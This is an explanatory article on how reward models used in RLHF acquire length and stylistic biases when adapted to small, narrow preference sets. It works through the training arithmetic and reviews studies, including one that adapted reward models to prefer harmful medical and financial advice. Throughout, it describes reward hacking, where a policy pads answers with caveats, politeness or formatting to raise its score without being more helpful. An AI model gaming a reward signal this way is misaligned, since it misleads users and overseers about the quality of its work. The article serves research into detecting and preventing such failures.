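# Length and stylistic inflation when reward models are adapted to narrow preference data

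## What is a reward model, and why adapt one to a single domain?

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Developers train it to predict which of two answers people prefer, then use its scores to train another language model, the policy, to write answers that score highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some teams start from a general reward model, already trained on large and varied preference data, and train it further on a small set of judgements from one field, such as medicine or fiction. During this further training, the reward model may learn to favor length, tone or format instead of what the field's judges valued, and the policy then produces more of those features.

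Suppose a team building an assistant for hospital pharmacists downloads a general reward model and pays pharmacists to compare 1,000 pairs of answers about drug interactions. The pharmacists tend to choose the answer that names the dangerous interaction and explains what to do about it. In about 70% of the pairs, that answer is also the longer one. The team fine-tunes the reward model on these pairs, sees its accuracy rise on held-out pairs, and trains the assistant against it. The assistant's reward scores rise, and its average answer grows from 180 words to 320. But when pharmacists see old and new answers side by side, they do not prefer the new ones, because the extra words are caveats and general advice to consult a doctor. Few experiments have followed this whole process from narrow data to a worse policy, and most of the evidence covers only one step.

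### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers usually start with an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small "head" that outputs a single number. The head computes this number from the model's internal state at the last token (word fragment) of the answer, so that state has to contain all the information about the answer's quality that the score will reflect.

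Scores become predictions through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, derives the training loss from this assumption. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, for each pair,

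$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score, and the function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the margin.

Suppose the pharmacists chose answer A over answer B, and the reward model gives A 1.2 and B 0.4. The margin is 0.8 and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model gives A a 69% chance of winning. The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. With the two scores swapped, A's predicted chance would be 31% and the loss 1.17. At a margin of 3, the loss is only 0.05. Each training step raises A's score relative to B's. The size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin equals the probability that the model gives to B, which is 0.31 in the first case, 0.69 with the scores swapped, and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Pairs that the model already orders correctly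 by a wide margin therefore have almost no effect on training.

Adding 100 to both scores changes none of these figures, because training fixes only the differences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that if two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the KL-penalised objective described below. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and cannot be compared with a 7 on another prompt or from another reward model. Developers impose a scale when they need a stable one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), for example, rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

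The loss also does not depend on why A won. Suppose A has 300 words and B has 220. A crude reward model that gives 0.01 points per word and ignores everything else would produce the same margin of 0.8, and so the same loss of 0.37, as a model that recognises drug interactions. Length would then be a spurious feature, meaning a property that is associated with being preferred in the data but is not why the answer is better.

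Even with perfect data, scoring each answer with a single number simplifies people's preferences. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book lists ways real preferences violate the underlying assumptions: they drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and in complex cases can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert still treats the Bradley-Terry form as a useful approximation, and it remains the standard one.

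### From a score to a policy

The simplest use of the score is best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the user gets the second. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* that this leaves the policy unchanged. Fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring answers is a separate technique called rejection sampling.

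Reinforcement learning does change the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, over many rounds. To stop the policy from drifting anywhere the score leads, developers keep a frozen copy of it from before training, the reference model, and charge a price for moving away from it. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

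$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It takes answers from the policy and averages how much higher their log-probability is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree on every answer, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model would rarely write. The weight $\beta$ sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the policy stays near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps some variety instead of collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

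When $\beta$ is small, even a modest difference in score has a large effect on the policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model produces two answers equally often and their scores differ by 0.8. The best policy produces the higher-scoring answer about 2.2 times as often when $\beta = 1$, and about 3,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. The effect is the same whether the 0.8 came from a correctly named interaction or from eighty extra words.

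Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that several 2026 recipes for training agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty towards a reference model. He links the penalty's smaller role to the spread of rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct final answer in mathematics, which are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. A program can't verify a pharmacist's judgement of an explanation in this way, so the case for a penalty looks stronger there.

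A popular algorithm for the reinforcement learning step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers that scored above the mean and lowers the probability of those below it. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers and a KL weight of 0.04. GRPO suits a reward model well because training on pairs also compares answers to the same prompt, and any constant added to all the scores cancels out.

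As a side effect, the division can give small differences in score as much weight as large ones. Four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 come out at −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four answers with scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts whose answers vary little in score. If four answers are equally good and their scores differ only because of a slight preference for length, GRPO still pushes the policy towards the longest one as strongly as if the scores differed widely. That is an inference from the arithmetic, and it applies to any reward model, adapted or not.

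Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's.

### Why teams adapt a reward model, and how

General reward models pool the judgements of many people on many subjects, and specialists may want something else. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking which films are the most valuable. Someone in a film seminar expects an answer about acting, cinematography and music, while someone in a business meeting would rather hear about commercial value. A reward model that receives only the question and the two answers has to rank them the same way for both people. Training on preference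 pairs from the domain can bring the model's rankings closer to what specialists prefer, as happened in creative writing with the LitBench data.

Preference pairs for a single domain are expensive to collect because, unlike general ones, they have to come from specialists. Cheng and colleagues avoided this cost by having ChatGPT play a practitioner in each of four fields (academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art) and answer about 13,000 questions in each role. For each field, they treated the answer written in that role as preferred over the others, which produced 52,000 pairs. Average answer length varied little between fields, from 137 to 145 words, but readability differed more. The experiment does concern adapted reward models, but it used no judgments from working specialists, and its data set is far larger than most teams could afford to label by hand.

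Adaptation usually means continued fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues describe three stages: training a language model, fine-tuning it into a general reward model, and fine-tuning it further with the same loss on the domain's pairs. The last stage is much smaller than the earlier ones. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) started from two open reward models whose makers had used 26 million preference pairs, and adapted each on 1,000 pairs from a single domain. They went through the data once in batches of 16, or about 63 weight updates. They were studying what happens when the pairs reward harmful advice, but their training procedure is ordinary. Lambert describes a single pass as common practice for reward models in general, to avoid overfitting.

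There is less agreement on the learning rate. Puri and Prakash used $10^{-5}$, ten times the rate used by Cheng and colleagues. Developers often lower the learning rate when they fine-tune a language model, but *LRHP* (2024) did not lower it when fine-tuning a reward model on pairs for a specific kind of preference. The paper's reason was that sets of such pairs are typically very small and so allow few updates.

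Fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights or only a small addition to them. The usual way to do the second is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. At rank 32, which Puri and Prakash use in their main experiments, the two thin matrices have about 262,000 entries in total, or 1.6% as many. LoRA saves memory, and switching off the corrections recovers the original weights, which makes it easy to compare the original and adapted models on identical text.

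Using a small adapter may not prevent a reward model from learning style, though. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that LoRA does not reliably teach facts and is better suited to stylistic preferences. The paper does not test reward models, but if the finding applies to them, an adapter trained on the pharmacists' pairs might learn their tone more readily than their knowledge of pharmacology. Several methods try to protect a reward model's general ability during adaptation, with differing aims and mixed results.

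### A fault in the scorer and its effect on the policy

Reward hacking is the broad term for what happened to the pharmacists' assistant. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy score that stands in for it. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation moves the policy towards answers that raise the proxy score while lowering the true objective. The survey puts verbosity, inflated politeness and formatting tricks in its most common class, where the policy amplifies surface traits that correlate with high scores but do nothing for the task. Its examples come from reward models and automated judges in general, not specifically from adapted reward models.

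Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Lambert explains that an over-optimised policy gets better at earning the score on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted. His example is verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

Length bias and length inflation often go by the same name, but the first is a fault in the reward model and the second is an effect on the policy. A reward model with length bias tends to score answers of equal quality by their length, favouring either long or short ones. In length inflation, optimisation makes the policy's answers longer without a matching gain in quality. Stylistic inflation is the same growth in a feature of tone, wording or format, such as apologies, headings or ornate adjectives.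 Inflation is a slightly broader notion than reward hacking because it includes cases where answers get longer but neither better nor worse.

Length bias in a reward model and growth in the policy's answer length can each occur without the other. A reward model with a strong length bias does little harm if $\beta$ is high, or if the policy's answers to a given prompt are all about the same length. Answers can also grow for reasons unrelated to the reward model. The original GRPO formula averages each answer's contribution over its tokens, so a poor long answer takes a smaller penalty per token than a poor short one. That alone could let length increase under an unbiased reward model.

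A change in length may also be what the judges wanted, so it is not by itself evidence of a fault. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* reports that fine-tuning language models on pairs in which people had preferred the more concise answer shortened the models' answers by 60%. The experiment did not involve an adapted reward model, but it is a reminder that narrow preference data can greatly shorten answers as well as lengthen them.

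The pharmacists' team could have checked for length bias before training any policy. It would have needed a plain and a padded version of each answer, a pharmacist's judgment that the two were equally good, and scores for both versions from the general and adapted reward models. Finding inflation requires a trained policy and specialists to read its answers.

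## Why does a small set of preference pairs teach length before quality?

Length differs between the two answers in almost every preference pair, but what a specialist cares about most, such as whether a dose is correct, may differ in only a few. A small data set can therefore contain hundreds of pairs in which length might explain the choice, and only a dozen in which the correctness of the dose might. Pretraining, the training loss and the way people build the pairs can strengthen the preference for length. Most experiments on this used reward models trained on whole data sets, so applying their results to adapted reward models is an inference.

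### Many reward functions fit the same pairs

Suppose the answers in the pharmacists' 1,000 pairs run from 150 to 350 words. One reward function adds points for length up to 350 words and then levels off, while another keeps adding points beyond that. Both give the same margin on every pair, so they have the same loss and the same accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection. They differ only when a policy writes an answer longer than 350 words, such as one of 600 words. Similarly, if every answer that names a dangerous interaction also opens with a line in bold, the pairs don't show whether the pharmacists wanted the warning or the bold type. In statistical terms, the data underdetermine the reward, because several functions fit the pairs equally well but score other answers differently.

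Large data sets can leave the same gap. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 preference pairs per task. In one task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. The spoon almost always approached from the front in the training examples, so the distance left to the mouth and the signed difference in position gave nearly the same ranking. The reward model learned the signed difference, which keeps improving after the spoon passes the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs was 97.6%, but the robot succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward.

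In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed that language reward models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate and still prefer different answers. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five base models that differed only in their pretraining seed and five fine-tuning seeds for each. On the two tasks with preference pairs, summarisation and helpful dialogue, the standard deviation of accuracy was less than one percentage point. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, including about answers that models from other runs scored poorly. Several adapted copies of one general reward model share their pretraining, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they have learned the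 right thing.

### How many pairs does it take to learn a feature?

An invented example puts numbers on the problem. Suppose one answer is longer in every pair, and the pharmacists choose the longer one 70% of the time. Most answers give the right dose adjustment, so only 5% of pairs set a right adjustment against a wrong one. In those pairs, the pharmacists choose the right one 90% of the time. Now fit a Bradley-Terry weight to each feature separately, coding it +1 when it favours the chosen answer, −1 when it favours the rejected one and 0 when the answers do not differ. The best-fitting weight and its approximate standard error (the typical error due to limited data) are

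$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

where $n$ counts the pairs in which the feature differs, and $p$ is the share of those in which it favours the chosen answer.

| | Length | Right dose adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Informative pairs out of 500 | 500 | 25 |
| Standard error with 500 pairs | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Informative pairs out of 50 | 50 | 2 or 3 |
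| Standard error with 50 pairs | 0.31 | too few pairs to estimate |
| Accuracy of a model that uses only this feature | 70% | 52% |

The pharmacists care far more about the dose than the length, as its larger weight shows. But the length weight is two standard errors from zero after about 27 pairs, while the dose weight takes about 184. With 50 pairs, the dose weight depends largely on chance. If three of those pairs are informative about the dose, there is a 73% chance that all three point the right way. The best-fitting weight is then infinite, and the learned value depends on when training stops. Otherwise, the best-fitting weight is at most 0.69.

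Accuracy on fixed test pairs would mislead the team too. A model that only counts words gets 70% right, while one that only checks the dose gets 52%, because the dose helps on just 5% of pairs and the model has to guess on the rest. Using length also lowers the average training loss by 0.082, compared with 0.018 for using the dose.

The reward model also learns length faster than it learns the dose. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse a simplified form of DPO that amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences between chosen and rejected answers. The same mathematics applies to a linear reward model on fixed features. At the start of training, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the average difference in its feature. In the example, that average is 0.4 for length ($0.7 - 0.3$) and 0.04 for the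 dose ($0.05 \times (0.9 - 0.1)$), so the first step changes the length weight ten times as much.

With enough training, the dose weight would overtake the length weight, and a short answer with the right dose would score higher than a long one with the wrong dose. Under plain gradient descent, though, the dose weight is only about 0.15 when the length weight reaches 0.70. Adaptation runs are short; Puri and Prakash's had about 63 updates. Optimisers that rescale the step for each weight, such as Adam, would narrow the gap in this toy model, but the size of that correction is hard to predict in a real network, where each feature is spread over many weights.

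Fitting the features separately leaves out one complication. Good answers may be longer because they contain more of what the judges want, and a joint fit gives length credit only for what quality leaves unexplained. In Moya and colleagues' formula, with one quality feature and one length feature on a common scale, the length weight is proportional to

$$\frac{\mu_L - c\,\mu_Q}{1-c^2}$$

where $\mu_L$ and $\mu_Q$ are the chosen answers' average advantages in length and quality, and $c$ is the correlation between the two differences. If $\mu_Q = 0.5$, $c = 0.6$ and $\mu_L = 0.3$, the numerator is zero, and length gets no weight even though chosen answers are longer.

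This only works if the reward model can measure quality accurately. If half the variation in its internal measure of quality is noise, the same calculation gives length a weight of 0.18, against 0.28 for quality. A language model can measure an answer's length almost exactly but is much less reliable at judging whether a dose is right, so training will tend to give length some of the weight that should go to quality.

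More pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of the dose weight more precise, but wouldn't remove a length weight that comes from how the data are distributed. Moya and colleagues prove this for their simplified setting and find the same pattern in a language model trained to choose hotels using DPO, without a separate reward model. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size were only correlated with the better choice. The model got 92% of comparisons right when that correlation held, 74% when it disappeared and 64% when it reversed.

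### Features that a language model picks up easily

A reward model starts from a language model that already represents some features more clearly than others. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature tends to have more influence after fine-tuning when it is easier to extract from the pretrained model and when the fine-tuning data contain more evidence for it. Length is probably easy to extract, and preference data probably contain a lot of evidence for it.

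Experiments on older language models fit this account. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on sentences that could be classified equally well by a grammatical rule or a superficial one. Pretraining could teach a model to favour the grammatical rule, but only with abundant data. In *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning* (2022), models fine-tuned on few examples favoured particular labels because of features unrelated to the task, and this bias shrank as the number of examples grew. Both papers studied text classifiers, but a reward model has much the same architecture and starts from the same kind of pretrained network.

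*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) also gives a proof for a toy case, the XOR problem, in which the right label depends on two inputs together and neither predicts it alone. The paper adds a spurious input that predicts the label by itself. Early in training with stochastic gradient descent, every neuron's weight on that input lines up with the sign of the neuron's effect on the output. Judging a drug interaction resembles XOR in that neither drug need be dangerous on its own. It is unknown how far the theorem applies to large pretrained models.

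The Bradley-Terry loss itself also introduces a bias. For the same prediction error, it makes larger updates on pairs whose answers lie farther apart in the network's final layer. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, split the size of each update into two factors: how wrong the predicted preference is, and the distance between the two answers in that layer. For the score head, the update size is exactly their product. Suppose two pairs each have a margin of zero, which makes the first factor 0.5. If the answers are 10 units apart in one pair and 1 unit apart in the other, the update sizes are 5 and 0.5.

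Two answers that differ by one digit in a dose may lie close together, while a page of added caveats probably moves an answer further. Pairs decided by the dose would then be rare and would also each have a weak effect on training. This is an inference, because Xie and colleagues did not test length. They did find that in RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest updates. Those pairs are often decided by a single error. Rescaling the loss to offset distance raised accuracy on them by more than 5%. The reward models had 2 to 3 billion parameters and were trained on 80,000 general pairs.

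### Confounds from how people build the pairs

Longer answers are also over-represented among chosen answers in general preference data, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links such imbalances to reward models' over-reliance on length and style. A narrow data set is likely to have stronger imbalances because fewer people and models contribute to it.

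Suppose three pharmacists label the 1,000 pairs, and the one who labels 600 of them likes numbered lists. The reward model will learn to score lists highly, and the standard errors above will make that preference look well established because they assume the pairs are independent. For a taste that varies from person to person, the effective sample size is closer to three than to 1,000, and another 1,000 pairs from the same three people would hardly help.

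Using only a few source models causes a similar problem. If most pairs compare a strong model with a weak one, and the strong one happens to write long answers with headings, then everything about its style predicts the pharmacists' choices. The reward model can do well by identifying which model wrote each answer.

When experts write the chosen answers and a language model writes the rejected ones, as in some medical data sets that use reference answers, authorship predicts the label in every pair. The formula for the weight has no finite solution at $p = 1$, so the weight on any feature that perfectly separates the two authors grows until training stops. The resulting bias can favour short answers. If the experts were pharmacists who write tersely, for example, the reward model would learn to penalise long answers, along with the language model's other habits. Testing on held-out pairs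 built the same way can't reveal the bias, because authorship predicts their labels too.

Synthetic pairs can have this structure even when no expert is involved. In Cheng and colleagues' role-play data, for example, the prompt that produced an answer also determined its label. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) describe the general case in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. A reward model's accuracy can stay high while spurious features correlate with the chosen answers, then fall sharply once that correlation breaks.

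### What reward models learn from real preference data

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, followed individual pairs through training to see where length bias came from. They trained Llama-7B reward models on three data sets, WebGPT (19,600 human comparisons of answers to questions), Stack (100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (40,000 synthetic pairs from dialogues). They averaged each training pair's margin over several passes through the data, leaving out the first, then grouped the pairs by average margin and checked how often the longer answer was chosen in each group.

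Most margins stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from most pairs. The chosen answer was usually the longer one in pairs with large positive margins and the shorter one in pairs with large negative margins, where the model was confidently wrong. The models may have learned to prefer longer answers from a small group of easy pairs and then applied that rule everywhere.

Singhal and colleagues also balanced the data by length, discarding pairs until the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. They then measured the correlation between length and score among eight new answers to the same prompt.

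| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Length correlation, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to a length weight of 0.23 in the Bradley-Terry example, yet the correlation between length and reward reached 0.72. The correlation can be high despite the small weight if the model has learned almost nothing else, because length then explains most of the small variation in scores. This is consistent with the near-zero margins and with the paper's finding that a policy trained on a length-only reward did about as well in simulated comparisons as one trained on a learned reward model.

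Balancing almost eliminated the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but it lowered accuracy by eight or nine points, leaving the WebGPT model barely better than chance. Some of the loss may come from having fewer pairs, and some from test pairs in which longer answers still win more often. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation. Many of RLCD's rejected answers came from a model that was asked to be unhelpful, so the chosen answers may differ from them in other ways that go with length in new text, such as how much they elaborate. This is a guess, but if it is right, matching word counts leaves the underlying confound in place.

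Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which pairs a reward model has to memorise and which it gets right without having trained on them. They used two collections of human judgements. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, with answers from 21 language models. The part of Community Alignment they used, which they call COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, with all answers from a single model.

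For each collection, they trained 25 reward models with 1 billion parameters, each on a different subset of the data. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets, and each person's pairs stayed together. To measure how far a pair was memorised, they took the average probability that models trained on the pair gave to the human choice, and subtracted the average for models that were not. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.40 scores 0.55, and the models tended to get it right only if they had trained on it. They then used a second set of models to relate these scores to properties of the answers and the people. A smaller run with 3-billion-parameter reward models led to the same conclusions.

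The models mainly memorised easy pairs. The more strongly people preferred the chosen answer, the better the models did on that pair after training on it, while performance on unseen pairs barely changed. Verhoeven and colleagues would rather models memorise subtle and contested cases and learn general rules for the obvious ones. On PRISM, their training loss set larger margins for stronger preferences, which probably contributed to the memorisation of easy pairs. But strength of preference was also the leading predictor of memorisation on COMMUNITY, which has no ratings of preference strength, so they had to estimate it from repeated prompts.

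The reward models also learned how each data set was assembled. On PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models scored some language models' styles highly and had to memorise the pairs in which people rejected those models' answers. On COMMUNITY, memorisation was high for people with at most a secondary education. Their English and topics were much like everyone else's, but nearly all had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The reward models never received this information directly and must have picked up traces of it in the prompts and choices. A clinic that collects pairs in two rounds, with different staff or instructions, could create the same artefact.

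The models relied too much on length and compliance. On unseen pairs, they did well when the chosen answer was longer or more complex, or did what the user had asked. They had to memorise the exceptions, and on PRISM the most strongly memorised pairs often had very brief chosen answers, some only one word long. A reward model has no memorised exception for a new prompt whose best answer is short, so it is likely to favour a longer one.

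Five held-out runs per pair give noisy estimates, and the analysis finds associations, not causes. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained their reward models from a base language model instead of adapting existing reward models. They made three passes through whole data sets, although validation accuracy was best after one. A model trained for a single pass on 1,000 pairs will probably memorise fewer exceptions, which would make it depend more on general rules such as length. But starting from a good general reward model might give it better rules to begin with. No experiment here separates these two effects.

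### Is the data alone to blame?

One result suggests that a reward model can learn to favor longer answers from data that do not obviously reward length. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a standard reward model on about 80,000 general pairs, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Including the prompt, the chosen examples averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707. The model's scores still correlated positively with length (0.533) on RM-Bench, a separate set of test answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the Bradley-Terry objective itself is prone to such shortcuts.

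The averages don't rule out a length preference in the data. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer in nine pairs and 1,300 tokens shorter in the tenth, chosen answers are 85 tokens shorter on average, close to the gap in Li and colleagues' data, yet the longer answer is chosen in 90% of pairs. The loss is computed on each pair, so the share of pairs in which the longer answer is chosen matters as well as the average difference in length. Longer answers might also be preferred for certain kinds of prompt, even if shorter ones are preferred overall.

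A correlation of 0.533 does not isolate length bias, because quality was not held fixed. If the longer answers in RM-Bench tend to be better, an unbiased model would also show a positive correlation. Li and colleagues' method, designed to remove length information from the reward model, only lowered the correlation to 0.468. Either the method removed little of the bias, or much of the correlation had another source. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes an earlier argument that spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias well, and that one has to separate an answer's desirability from the amount of information it carries.

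The data are probably not the only cause, though. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already undergone preference training before Li and colleagues used it, so it may have already associated length with quality. Xie and colleagues show that the loss gives some pairs more influence than others for reasons unrelated to the judges' preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models scored new answers differently after training on identical pairs, so something besides the pairs must have affected the scores.

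An adapted reward model's length bias depends on the general model's starting weights as much as on the new pairs. Suppose the general model has a length weight of 0.85, and the pharmacists' team balances its pairs so that the longer answer wins exactly half the time. In the simple model above, the balanced pairs push that weight towards zero, initially about as hard as the unbalanced pairs would have pushed a weight up from zero. But a run of a few dozen updates may end well before the weight reaches zero, which would leave the adapted model with a length bias that isn't in the pharmacists' data.

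## What changes inside a general reward model after a thousand narrow pairs?

A general reward model starts adaptation with useful judgement as well as old biases, and a short run on narrow pairs can weaken that judgement. Puri and Prakash trained one to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. Afterwards, the average margin by which sound advice outscored harmful advice fell from 37 points to 3, and the model scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of test pairs, up from none. This is direct evidence of how adaptation can affect a reward model's ability to separate good advice from bad, but any implications for length and tone are an inference.

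### The politeness run

Puri and Prakash tested whether a reward model that learns to prefer harmful advice in one field also comes to prefer it in others. In the harmful runs, they used 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice and labelled the harmful answer as chosen. The politeness run was the control. It used the same settings and number of pairs, so any change that appeared in both kinds of run could not depend on harmful content.

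They adapted two of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, which they call RM-Llama and RM-Qwen. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had trained both using only the Bradley-Terry loss. Style affected RM-Llama's accuracy unusually little. On RM-Bench, it picked the right answer in 97.0% of the easy comparisons, where style favours that answer, and in 86.5% of the hard ones, where style favours the wrong answer. RM-Qwen's accuracy fell further, from 91.9% to 70.1%.

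In one control pair, the user gets pounding headaches every afternoon at work. The chosen answer thanks the user for reaching out, sympathises, and recommends water, breaks and a doctor if the headaches persist. The rejected answer gives much the same advice in a flatter tone, but also names two possible causes, caffeine withdrawal and eye strain. Puri and Prakash acknowledge that the politer answers tended to be less specific in this way. The politer answers were also 29% longer on average and had 37% more hedging words, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected answers did. The control therefore resembles the confounded data sets a real team might collect, although language models wrote all of it.

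For testing, Puri and Prakash used 799 new pairs from eight fields, each with one sound and one harmful answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro had written the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the test pairs, so a reward model could not do well just by recognising one generator's style. The results for RM-Llama were:

| | Before adaptation | Politeness run | Harmful medical run | Harmful financial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
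| Average score of sound advice minus harmful advice | 37.1 | 3.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Standard deviation of that difference | 13.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Pairs in which the harmful answer scored higher | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 95.5% or 97.6% |

The paper gives both figures in the last cell. RM-Qwen showed the same pattern: its average difference fell from 20.7 to 3.1 in the politeness run, and harmful preferences rose from 0% to 7.3%. Almost all the results come from single training runs, and both models come from one developer, so another model or random seed might give quite different numbers.

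In the politeness run, the average score difference between sound and harmful advice fell about twelvefold, but the standard deviation fell only about sixfold. Dividing every score by 12 would have reduced both equally and left the order of every pair unchanged. If the differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 2.3, about 9% of them fall below zero, close to the 9.5% that Puri and Prakash observed.

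The damage was greatest in medicine, the field of the training pairs. After the politeness run, RM-Llama preferred the harmful answer in 22% of medical pairs, compared with 3% of financial pairs and 2% of pairs about relationships. When Puri and Prakash updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the medical figure reached 40%. On a separate set of 800 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, such as what the user should do when bored, the average score difference and its standard deviation both fell to about a fifth of their earlier values, but the ranking reversed in almost no pairs.

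That pattern is unwelcome for a team like the pharmacists', which adapts the model to use it in its own field. But part of the 22% may have arisen because the reward model learned to score reassuring answers higher, as well as losing some of its ability to recognise dangerous ones. The control's training pairs rewarded reassurance, and the harmful answers in the test tended to be more reassuring.

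### How the scores shrink

These reward models compute a score from two vectors, or lists of numbers. One is the final layer's activation at the last token, $h$, and the other holds the weights of the score head, $w$. The score is their dot product,

$$r = w \cdot h = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two vectors. In RM-Llama, $\|w\|$ is about 0.99 and $\|h\|$ about 145, and adaptation hardly changed either length. The head's direction hardly moved either, although training was free to change it. Almost all the change in the scores therefore came from the direction of $h$.

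Before adaptation, the average sound answer had a cosine of 0.209, which gives a score of about 30, and the average harmful answer had a cosine of −0.049, which gives about −7. After the politeness run, the average sound answer had a cosine of 0.001 and a score of 0.1, and the average harmful answer had a cosine of −0.020 and a score of −2.9. The difference in scores shrank from about 37 points to 3, mostly because sound answers lost their high scores.

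Puri and Prakash also measured the angle between the activations of the two answers in each pair. A small angle means the model represents the two answers almost identically at the token that determines the score. In RM-Llama, the angle fell from 27.6° to 4.0° in the politeness run, and to between 3.5° and 4.0° in the harmful runs. At 27.6°, the distance between two vectors of length 145 is about 69. Since the head's length is about 1, the two scores can differ by at most about 69 points, whatever the head's direction. At 4.0°, the limit is about 10 points.

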